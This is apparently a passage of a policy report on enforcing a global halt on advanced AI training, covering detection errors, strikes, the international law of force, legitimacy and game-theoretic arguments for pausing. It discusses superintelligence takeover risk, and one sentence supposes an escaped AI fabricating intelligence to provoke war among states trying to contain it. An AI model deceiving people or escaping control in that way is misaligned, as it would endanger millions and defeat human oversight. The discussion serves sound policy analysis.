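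Suppose that 2,000 sites around the world look suitable and that two of them are secretly training forbidden models. Suppose also that a test correctly flags 90% of the secret sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 1.8 of the secret sites on average, along with about 100 innocent ones. The chance that any flagged site is guilty is then

1.8 / (1.8 + 99.9) = 1.8%

A second test of the same quality, applied only to the flagged sites, raises this to about 24%, and a third raises it to 85%. But requiring all three would miss 27% of the secret sites, because each test misses some. These figures hold only if the tests' errors are independent. A satellite image, a sales record and an employee's report might meet that condition, but three analysts' readings of the same image would not.

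The odds are much worse for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts. If one of 30,000 were a secret training site, the first test would also raise about 1,500 false alarms. Inspections could clear innocent sites without anyone bombing them, but the MIRI draft normally limits them to 20 a year in each country. If all 100 or so false alarms from the first example were in one country, inspectors would need five years to visit them.

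A strike on the wrong building has a precedent. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, partly because a soil sample reportedly contained an ingredient of nerve gas. The United States never produced convincing public proof that the factory made weapons, and Sudan lost one of its main sources of medicine. A coalition that made such a mistake would also find it harder to get support for its next strike, even with better evidence.

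Whether a false alarm is worse than a missed site depends on what the site could produce. The case for risking a false alarm is much weaker for a training run just over the treaty's limit, and analysts are also most likely to confuse runs of that size with something else.

### What a strike would leave behind

Even an attack on the right building might not end the project, because a copy of the model could survive elsewhere. Developers could send a finished model of about 2 terabytes to another city in under half an hour over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. An unfinished model saved with everything needed to resume training is several times larger, but they could still move it within hours.

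Suppose the coalition destroys the 145,000-chip site on day 80 of its 100-day run, but the developers have a recent copy of the model elsewhere. A fifth of the training remains, which a second site with 29,000 chips and about 40 megawatts could finish in another 100 days. The strike would have delayed the model by about 80 days, and the coalition would now have to find a smaller site.

The staff would probably survive a strike at night and remember which methods had worked, so their second attempt should need less trial and error.

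To work out how many chips remained, the coalition would need to know how many the holdout had owned. If sales records showed 200,000 deliveries and the destroyed building had held 145,000, the other 55,000 would be somewhere else. At the speeds assumed here, those could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 hours and reach 1.9 × 10²⁶ in 100 days. If the coalition couldn't tell how full the building had been, it wouldn't know whether to search for 55,000 chips or twice that many. Inspectors could count the chips in the wreckage, but only if the government that had just been bombed let them in. Iran has so far refused to give inspectors that kind of access.

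## Who may lawfully authorize force

A coalition would need legal authority to attack a holdout, even with good evidence that it was training a forbidden model. In October 2026 the blog Future of Citizenship, in *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, asked how international law treats the use of force to stop rogue AI. The title refers to the rule that states must keep their agreements. A state that never joined a halt would not be bound by it, so the coalition would have to rely on the general law of force, under which only the UN Security Council could clearly authorize an attack.

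### The ban on force and the right of self-defense

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter's two main exceptions are self-defense and action by the Security Council. A government can also let foreign forces act on its own territory.

The Charter's ban on threats creates a legal problem for deterrence. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) reasoned that if a use of force would be unlawful, a declared readiness to use it is unlawful too. A coalition that publicly promised to bomb any outsider's training site would therefore break the Charter just by making the threat, unless the strike itself would be lawful. Yudkowsky's advice to warn holdouts clearly and the threats behind MAIM both have this problem.

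Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, however dangerous the model may be. Many governments and lawyers also accept self-defense against an attack that is about to begin, a position they trace to the *Caroline* affair. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the force had to be proportionate to that need.

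A holdout's training run would normally fail Webster's test. The holdout isn't planning to attack anyone, the run may last for months, and the coalition can still try sanctions or demand access. The Security Council took a similarly strict view when it condemned Israel's raid on Osirak in Resolution 487. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the ICJ said that Article 51 does not let a state use force merely to protect its perceived security interests.

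Force would be easier to justify legally against an AI that had already escaped and was attacking hospitals. Some governments claim a right to act against an armed group in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group's attacks, and the United States relied on this doctrine to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Terranova (2023), who examines the doctrine in connection with AI, suggests dropping "unable", which would protect a poor country that was trying to shut down an illegal cluster but lacked the means. Either version of the doctrine requires an attack that has happened or is imminent.

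### What would have to change

The most promising change for the coalition would be a looser definition of imminence. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that governments facing terrorist attacks should consider how likely and how large an attack is, and whether they will have another chance to stop it. Britain and Australia endorsed his approach in 2017. It partly suits AI because developers can copy a finished model, so the last chance to stop it may come before training ends. But the approach loosens only the timing requirement. Somebody must still be preparing an attack, and a government that sincerely expects its AI to cure diseases is not preparing one.

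Supporters of a halt would also want the law to consider small chances of enormous harm. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. The *Caroline* test does not weigh expected deaths. If it did, any government that feared a rival's virus laboratory or nuclear program could invoke it to justify force, using its own estimate of the probability.

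In 2004 a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan considered when states may use force against serious threats that are not imminent. It advised governments with good evidence for preventive force to take their case to the Security Council, which could authorize the use of force. The panel thought that letting states decide alone posed too great a risk to world order, because allowing one state to do so would mean allowing every state to.

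Repeated practice can change international law, but only if other states come to accept the practice as lawful. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes the 2026 attack on Iran as the latest in an escalating American pattern of treating the ban on force as optional. On this view, the United States is breaking the rule, and its conduct gives a coalition no new right to use force.

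Weakening the UN Charter's ban on force might also make superintelligence more dangerous. Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, partly credit the Charter for how few states now declare war. They fear that a superintelligence created in a world where war is still normal could help a state seek global domination, or seek it for itself. A coalition that made preventive war more acceptable would add to that danger, although someone who expects any superintelligence to be fatal would probably think the risk worth taking.

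### Why the treaty doesn't bind an outsider

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". States that join a halt can promise one another to stop selling chips to an outsider, and even not to treat a strike on it as aggression, but these promises don't give them a right to strike. Article 103 of the UN Charter also puts UN members' Charter obligations ahead of their duties under any other treaty.

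A state can accept a treaty's rules without becoming a party. Scher and colleagues suggest this for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. The coalition could seek similar declarations from governments that object to joining for diplomatic reasons.

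Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state was forced into it by a threat or use of force, such as bombing, that violates the UN Charter. Economic pressure doesn't have this effect, so a signature obtained through sanctions would probably be valid.

A strike on a state outside the coalition would almost certainly be unlawful. The coalition has a better case against a member that cheats, because that member agreed to Protective Actions when it joined. Agreeing to force in advance has some precedent in the African Union's founding treaty, which gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But lawyers dispute whether such consent still counts once the target government objects, and Article 53 of the UN Charter requires the Security Council to authorize enforcement by regional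 organizations. A strike on a cheating member would therefore still be legally doubtful.

The long-term remedy is a rule that nearly every state accepts, which could eventually become customary law and bind most of the remaining states too. Koh and Walton (2026) think in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings from AI companies' leaders call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. But custom usually takes years to form, and a state that objects consistently from the start can stay exempt.

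### What the Security Council could do

The Security Council can bind states that never joined the halt, because UN members agree under Article 25 to carry out its decisions. It must first find a threat to the peace under Article 39, which does not define the term. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, so the threat need not be military.

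The Security Council could then act in stages. Under Article 40, it could call for provisional measures that don't affect the parties' legal claims, such as pausing a training run while inspectors investigate. Under Article 41, it could order sanctions or cut the holdout's communications. Article 42 allows military action if those measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The Council would therefore not have to wait for sanctions to fail, which matters when a training run may finish in weeks.

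Iran is a close precedent. The NPT does not ban uranium enrichment, and Iran claimed a right to it. In July 2006 the Security Council nevertheless demanded, under Article 40, that Iran suspend enrichment, and it imposed sanctions that December after Iran refused. The Council could use the same method to make training AI systems above a fixed limit unlawful. It can also set rules for all states, as it did in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires them to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. India objected at the time that the Council was taking on the powers of a legislature.

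The Security Council has no forces of its own. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes how American international lawyers debated a world air force in 1944, which an international council could use at once for "police action". Enthusiasm had faded by the time the great powers met some months later to plan the UN. The Charter kept a weaker version, in which members would hold national air force units ready for urgent joint action, but governments never made the agreements needed to provide them. In practice, the Council authorizes willing states to act. If it authorized force to uphold an AI halt, it would have to word the resolution tightly, since the United States and Britain claimed that resolutions dating back to 1990 authorized their 2003 invasion of Iraq.

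The main obstacle is the veto. A decision needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no vote against from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A permanent member accused of secret AI training could block action against itself, because a party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on sanctions or force. If the United States and China led the halt, Russia would be the most likely permanent member to protect a holdout, as it has protected North Korea. But Russia trails both countries in AI and might welcome a rule that stopped them. It could let a resolution pass by abstaining, which in the Council's practice does not count as a veto. The General Assembly could recommend action after a veto, but most lawyers doubt that this would make force lawful.

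### Sabotage below the level of force

Sabotage can also be an unlawful use of force. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study of how international law applies to cyberattacks, classifies Stuxnet as a use of force because it broke machinery. Some of its experts thought Stuxnet was serious enough to count as an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right of self-defense. The same reasoning would apply to malware that burned out a data center's chips or transformers.

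Most governments hold that only the gravest uses of force justify self-defense, but the United States holds that any unlawful use of force can. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, repeated this view in 2012. It makes it easier for a holdout to claim self-defense against the United States, even if American sabotage destroyed only a few racks of chips.

Corrupting a training run without breaking anything would probably not be force, but it could still violate the ban on intervention. That ban forbids one state to coerce another over matters the other is free to decide, and a country outside the halt is free to decide whether to train AI. France and Germany, among others, also hold that a cyberattack can violate a state's sovereignty even if it coerces nobody. Britain denies that this separate rule exists. The effects may reach well beyond the training run, since AI is beginning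 to underpin key sectors and services, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026).

The law of countermeasures permits some otherwise unlawful acts in response to another state's breach, but only to make the offender comply. The response must be proportionate, reversible where possible, and stop short of force, and the injured state should normally ask the offender to comply first. A cyberattack that temporarily shuts down a cheating member's computing cluster might qualify, although secrecy is hard to reconcile with the duty to ask first. Manheim's proposal to punish defectors by more than they could gain would not qualify, so states would have to agree to it in advance.

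The coalition would first have to identify an international obligation that a state outside the halt had breached. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states are already obliged to regulate AI, partly because they must protect the right to life. Another possible basis is the customary duty to prevent serious harm across borders. In July 2025 the ICJ advised that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate even if they have not joined the climate treaties. Extending this to AI is plausible, but no court has done so. The right to life would also limit the enforcers, because governments may normally kill in law enforcement only when it is absolutely necessary to stop an imminent threat to life. Yudkowsky compares enforcement of a halt to lawful policing, but a night strike on a data center would be hard to justify under that standard.

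A state can plead necessity even if the other state has breached no obligation. The plea can excuse an act short of force if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril" and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the ICJ accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but rejected Hungary's plea because the dangers were too uncertain. Someone who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone might think AI passes this test, but a government that puts the chance at 10% could not honestly claim that the peril is certain.

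| Measure | Against a member that cheats | Against a state that never joined |
|---|---|---|
| Visa bans and export controls | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| Sanctions that break another treaty | Possible countermeasure | Needs another breach or a Council decision |
| Sabotage without physical damage | Possible countermeasure | Needs another breach or a plea of necessity |
| Sabotage that destroys hardware | Disputed advance consent, or the Council | The Council |
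| Airstrike | Disputed advance consent, or the Council | The Council |

### Who would be enforcing the rule

A lawful strike could still be unfair, and some people will defend an unlawful one. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over atrocities in Kosovo without the Security Council's authorization, and an independent international commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". Journalists and refugees had reported those atrocities, whereas a coalition attacking a data center would be asking the world to trust a forecast of harm.

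Many governments would also distrust the enforcers, because the United States and China lead the industry they would be policing. Under the MIRI draft, a university in Brazil would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector to train a medium-sized model. Either inspector could refuse for commercial reasons or to keep a rival weak. Either government could also veto an exemption for medical AI.

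Supporters of a halt reply that the danger falls on people everywhere, most of whom never agreed to the risk. Brazilians may not have consented to the coalition's rule, but they also haven't consented to a holdout risking their lives. This is a good reply to the claim that a sovereign state may train whatever it likes. It shows that everyone has an interest in stopping the holdout, but not that Washington and Beijing should decide when to attack. It also depends on the danger being real, which a sincere holdout denies.

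### The precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Critics could compare a halt to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides its members into two classes. The five that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, and all the others gave up the right to build them. In return, the treaty recognized the others' right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five promised to negotiate toward disarmament. More than half a century later, the five still have thousands of warheads. India never joined, and in 1998 its future foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

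An AI halt would be more equal in one important respect, because it would bar every state from building superintelligence. The states leading in AI would also bind themselves first and give up the most. The United States would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, while a poor country would give up training runs it could not have afforded.

Other parts of the draft would preserve the existing order. There is a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between members, but not for sales of the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues fear that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. The draft also restricts research into better chips, so a country without a chip industry would find it hard to develop one. Military and intelligence data centers could get less intrusive monitoring, which would mostly benefit countries that have many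 of them. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement might suffer if members saw this as unfair.

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other leading naval powers accepted limits below what they already had and scrapped dozens of large warships. But the treaty also fixed the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving. Self-restraint by the leading powers may therefore not be enough to keep a rising power inside an unequal agreement.

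Poorer states would also lose whatever more advanced AI might have done for medicine or farming, and they arguably need those gains most. Scher and colleagues would exempt narrow systems in fields such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. MIRI's team would offer help to poorer members, and the bargain would be fairer if that help were mandatory. The draft lets members buy AI chips, but that does little for a government that can't afford them.

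A member could also attack an old enemy on the pretext of a training run that only its own intelligence services had seen. The draft's limits on attackers and its review after an attack would be more effective if someone other than the attacker had to examine the evidence beforehand.

### Conditions for more legitimate enforcement

Outsiders would have better reason to accept enforcement if it met the conditions below. The MIRI draft clearly meets only two of the eight.

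| Condition | Does the MIRI draft meet it? |
|---|---|
| The enforcers obey the same limits | Yes, although sensitive military sites may get lighter monitoring |
| Force comes after milder measures | Yes, except when time is short |
| Many states help make the rules | Partly: all may join, but the United States and China decide |
| Members share the benefits | Partly: members may buy chips, and narrow uses are exempt |
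| The halt has agreed conditions for ending | Partly: Scher and colleagues suggest some but leave the details open |
| An independent body reviews any attack | Partly: there is a review, but the attacker may sit on the reviewing council |
| A neutral body confirms the facts before force | No: any member may act on its own reading |
| The accused gets a hearing, even if it never joined | No: only members have this right |

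The 15-seat council in the companion draft on the If Anyone Builds It website would better satisfy the third and sixth conditions, but it might deter the two governments whose membership matters most. The last condition would be much easier to meet, because a coalition could give an outsider the same five days to explain itself that members get. The warning would also give the outsider time to move a copy of its model, so the coalition might have to shorten the deadline when a training run was nearly finished. If the run had months to go, five days would make little difference, and the explanation might show that the suspected building was harmless, such as a paper mill.

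## Does the need for force count against a halt?

Many critics think the need for force is reason enough to reject a halt. They argue that the first determined holdout will defeat a halt unless governments are willing to fight for it, and that this willingness adds a risk of war between great powers to the danger from AI. Governments may also run that risk without stopping dangerous AI, because the holdout could have a second site or another state could start its own project. On this view, a halt would be worse than a policy that makes AI safer without threatening anyone.

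A halt that only partly works might also be worse than none. If careful companies stop while secret state programs continue, the least careful developers take the lead. Critics cite the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention and kept making biological weapons until the early 1990s. Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well enforcement of their draft agreement would work, and that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

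In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, written for a 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argues that a global pause would probably fail. She would oppose one even if it worked, because the machinery needed to enforce it would make a permanent global tyranny more likely. That danger would exist even without military strikes. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse powers to track chips and researchers, but they reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. Their reply is good if superintelligence is coming soon, but weaker if it is decades away, because the surveillance would then begin long before the danger it was meant to prevent.

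One critic wrote in 2023 that governments worried enough about AI to risk nuclear war could instead spend billions or even trillions of dollars on safety research. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other international efforts fail. Such research would make whoever first deploys a superintelligence more likely to know how to control it.

### The force behind ordinary law

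Yudkowsky replies that a halt would rest on force the way tax law does, and that force would seldom be needed. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks supporters discredit a policy merely by mentioning force.

But a state can police its citizens with little risk because it is far stronger than any of them. Arresting a tax evader doesn't endanger a million other people. A coalition led by the United States and China would have a similar advantage over a small, poor country, but not over Russia.

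Many international rules also work reasonably well with much less force. In a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader pointed out that governments never signed an agreement to use such force against nuclear proliferation. Even so, far fewer countries built the bomb than many experts had feared. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the 2023 debate, describes how the participants thought a pause would work, and airstrikes are not among the measures it lists. Governments would monitor chips at home, refuse to export them to outsiders, and otherwise rely on the usual diplomatic pressure.

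Scher and colleagues want stricter enforcement than the nuclear treaty has because even one failure of a halt would be too many. That argument doesn't depend on the nature of law, so the comparison with taxes adds little to it.

### How rare a credible threat would make strikes

A threat may never have to be carried out if everyone believes it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a hypothetical alliance that includes the United States, China and Russia, and predicts that even a leader who doubted the danger wouldn't want to "try their luck against that coalition".

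One critic tested this in 2023 by reversing the roles. Suppose Xi Jinping announces that AI threatens everyone's survival, and that China will bomb American data centers unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months. The critic puts the chance of Washington complying at under 1%. American officials would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more demands. They would probably speed up their research and hide their data centers. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or risk nuclear war.

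The example is somewhat unfair as an argument against a halt, because a halt's members would have announced the rule in advance and obeyed it themselves. The critic anticipates this objection and answers that a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty would still react as the United States does in the example. That is probably true of a great power, but a country without nuclear weapons or a strong protector would have much more reason to give in.

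This difference between targets weakens the case for deterrence, because a threat can prevent nine strikes in ten and still leave most of the danger of war. Suppose 20 states would like to build the forbidden AI, and the threat stops 18 of them. If a strike on either of the other two carried a 1% risk of a great war, the total risk would be about 2%. But the two that defy the coalition are probably the best armed or the best protected, and if a strike on each carried a 10% risk, the total would be 19%.

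### States that would rather not build it

If governments understood the danger, most of them might not need threatening. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues this from the same assumptions as the usual case for racing, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. A weapon that powerful would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. It would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, and give the few people in charge of it power over their own country. On these assumptions, a state should prefer that nobody builds it.

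Critics of a halt usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman describe it as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs to one of two states:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
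| This state races | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 0 and the 2, but their text requires this version.) If p is the chance that the rival holds back, this state should hold back too when

10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%. A state that believed these payoffs would therefore need very little trust. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect, and that once leaders shared this view, the mere prospect of war "may be enforcement enough".

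The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. Katzke and Futerman also give an example of a rational state going ahead, in which the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. Inspections or coercion would have to bring the 20% below 10% to change that decision. Even a state that fears superintelligence therefore has to believe that the other side is holding back before it will stop.

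Roussel and colleagues find that a trust dilemma is only one of four possible situations in their game between a leader and a follower. For two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give these ranges:

| Losing control is this many times as bad as winning is good | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 | Races whatever the other does |
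| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Holds back only if the other does |
| More than about 8.9 | Holds back whatever the other does |

In the fourth situation, Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. Evenly matched rivals need a ratio of 8.9 before they hold back without trusting each other. The required ratio is only about 3.7 when the leader has a 90% chance of winning, so inspections matter most when the race is close.

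These figures contradict the LessWrong essay *Why I Think Pause Is Impossible*, which claims that no rational state that wants to survive can choose to pause, however dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. The essay adds that a pause could work only if the game were repeated indefinitely. Repetition does help in a prisoner's dilemma, because players can punish cheating in the next round. But the model of Roussel and colleagues has only one round, and pausing is still the best choice when the feared loss is large enough.

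It is unclear whether real governments fear the loss that much. Yudkowsky notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against nuclear proliferation despite their hostility, because neither side's leaders expected to fare well in a nuclear war. A critic of his essay replied that many people see AI as a race the first country can win outright, and that governments act on the payoffs they perceive.

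The evidence on perceptions is mixed. Roussel and colleagues cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. But Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that his administration wants global dominance in AI and shows little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human aims.

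The argument from self-interest might therefore reduce the number of states a coalition has to coerce, but it is less likely to remove the need for coercion. Yudkowsky and Soares hold nearly the same view of informed governments as Katzke and Futerman, but they keep force as a last resort in case a government never accepts the danger.

### The risk of war without a halt

The objection assumes that refusing a halt avoids the risk of war, but states might attack one another's AI projects anyway. MAIM is built on that expectation. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

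- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do. In that case they aren't racing either, and the country has no need to race against them.
- It keeps the project secret. This is unlikely, given the buildings, power and supplies involved.
- Its rivals expect to win. The race must then be so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Security doesn't solve the problem, because rivals that can steal the work keep up, and rivals that can't steal it have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

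Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They think officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case few governments would start a war over it. That would lower the risk of war in a race, but it doesn't help the case against a halt much, because officials who thought this way wouldn't fight to enforce a halt either. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more dangerous, so a race could cause a war indirectly.

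This reply works well against people who would rather race, but less well against those who want neither a race nor a halt. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing toward superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could start one. If they are right, joint safety research without threats might carry less risk of war than either a race or a halt backed by force.

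### A test for a single strike

The arguments so far concern policies. A particular strike calls for the same expected-value comparison as the nuclear risk in Yudkowsky's TIME article, now counted in deaths and with the strike's chance of success as a separate term. The strike lowers expected deaths if

r × s × Lx > e × Lw

Here r is the chance that the project ends in catastrophe, s is the chance that the strike prevents it, and Lx is the number of deaths in the catastrophe. On the other side, e is the chance that the strike starts a great war, and Lw is the number of deaths in that war. Dividing both sides by Lw gives the highest acceptable value of e.

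The figures below are illustrative, with 8 billion deaths in the catastrophe and 2 billion in the war.

| Chance of catastrophe (r) | Chance the strike prevents it (s) | Highest acceptable chance of war (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.8% |

The limit falls by a factor of 25 from the first row to the last, although both sets of estimates are within the range that informed people hold. A strike on a small country with no powerful allies might stay within even the strictest of these limits.

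The value of s should include only the chance of success that the strike adds. If sanctions alone had a 30% chance of stopping the project, and sanctions followed by a strike had a 50% chance, s would be 20%.

### What the test leaves out

A coalition might have to strike more than once. If each of ten strikes carries a 2% risk of a great war, the chance that at least one of them starts it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

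If the ten strikes hit ten separate projects, both the benefits and the risks add up. But if a single holdout keeps rebuilding, all ten strikes prevent the same catastrophe, and the coalition should compare the full 18% risk with the limit. In the most favorable row of the table, the campaign's risk is just under the limit. If the campaign's chance of success were 40% instead of 50%, the limit would be 16% and the risk would exceed it.

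The value of r is also very uncertain. Scher and colleagues' figure of around 10%, taken from expert estimates, covers all AI development, and the risk from one project slightly above a treaty limit would be much smaller. In a review, Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "unproven". The 2023 critic who imagined the Chinese ultimatum also points out that safety research would be much better funded in a world worried enough to enforce a halt, and r might be lower than it is today. A holdout would benefit only if it used that research, so the coalition would have reason to share it.

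Uncertainty doesn't always favor restraint. An official who thinks r is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% should use the average, about 5%, because the test depends on expected deaths. But when several governments can each decide to strike, the most alarmed one decides for everyone. Rendall and colleagues describe this problem, the unilateralist's curse, among AI developers, and it applies to attackers too. If each of ten governments has an independent 5% chance of badly overestimating the danger and attacking a harmless site, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The same 2023 critic warned that an AI that had already escaped control might fabricate the evidence to start a war between the countries trying to contain it. This is speculative, but false intelligence has brought governments close to using force before.

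Other holdouts reduce the benefit of a strike. Suppose four projects are under way, each with an independent 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 34%. Permanently destroying one project lowers it to 27%, a reduction of 7 points, compared with 10 if it were the only project. The strike might frighten the other three into stopping, or it might convince them to hide their work and finish sooner.

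Counting future generations can outweigh every other factor in the test. If extinction prevents the lives of hundreds of billions of people, Lx might be 800 billion. The strictest limit in the table then rises from 0.8% to 80%, so a strike with a one-in-five chance of removing a 1% risk of extinction would pass the test even if it would very probably start a world war. Some people accept that conclusion, while others take it as a sign that expected deaths are a poor guide when the numbers are this large. A great war could also prevent many future lives, particularly if civilization never recovered, so anyone who counts the future lives lost to extinction must also count those lost to war.

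Finally, many people believe that killing can be wrong even when it would save more lives. Most would not let a surgeon kill one healthy patient for organs that would save five others. The 2023 critic imagines Uganda building an AI to cure a disease that plagues the country, and thinks it would be wrong to bomb Uganda for breaking a treaty it never signed, even if the coalition offered compensation. The engineers in the building may believe they are saving lives, and the people who would die in a wider war had no part in the project. Defenders of a strike can reply that it targets machines and that the coalition would warn people to leave. That makes the strike itself easier to defend, but it doesn't settle whether the coalition may expose millions of bystanders to the risk of war. Many who accept such limits on killing would still allow exceptions to prevent human extinction, though they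 would probably ask for much stronger evidence than a 1% estimate.

### Three separate conclusions

People on both sides often conflate three claims: that force would sometimes be justified, that a halt needs a threat of force, and that a halt is therefore a bad idea.

The first claim is about particular cases, so someone could support a strike on an exceptionally reckless project even if no halt existed. The second is about what works, and it could be false even if the first is true, because export controls might be enough against every state that is likely to refuse. Katzke and Futerman largely reject the second claim, while Yudkowsky accepts both and still wants a halt.

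The third claim needs further argument. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls a moratorium "aspirational, but not a viable plan", yet its own proposal relies on threats to sabotage and even bomb data centers. Its objection is therefore about feasibility, and couldn't consistently be about force as such. One reader of the TIME article did base the third claim on the need for force. He refused to support bombing data centers under any legal framework, but thought that without enforcement only the most ethical developers would obey, so he declined to sign any of the open letters. His position is consistent, though it depends on his view that milder enforcement would fail.

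Anyone who doesn't rule force out entirely can judge the third claim only by comparing whole policies. The next table compares them using invented figures, again assuming that an AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and a great war would kill 2 billion.

| Policy | Chance of AI catastrophe | Chance of great war | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained race | 10% | 3% | 860 million |
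| Joint safety research without a halt | 5% | 1% | 420 million |
| Halt with sanctions and chip controls only | 4% | 1% | 340 million |
| Halt backed by force | 3% | 4% | 320 million |

On these figures, the halt backed by force has the highest risk of war but the fewest expected deaths. If its risk of war were 6% instead of 4%, its expected deaths would rise to 360 million, and the halt without force would be better. That would be a reason to drop the threat of force but keep the halt. A case against any halt would require further evidence, such as evidence that joint research alone could cut the chance of catastrophe to 3.5%. Expected deaths under that policy would then be 300 million, fewer than under either kind of halt.
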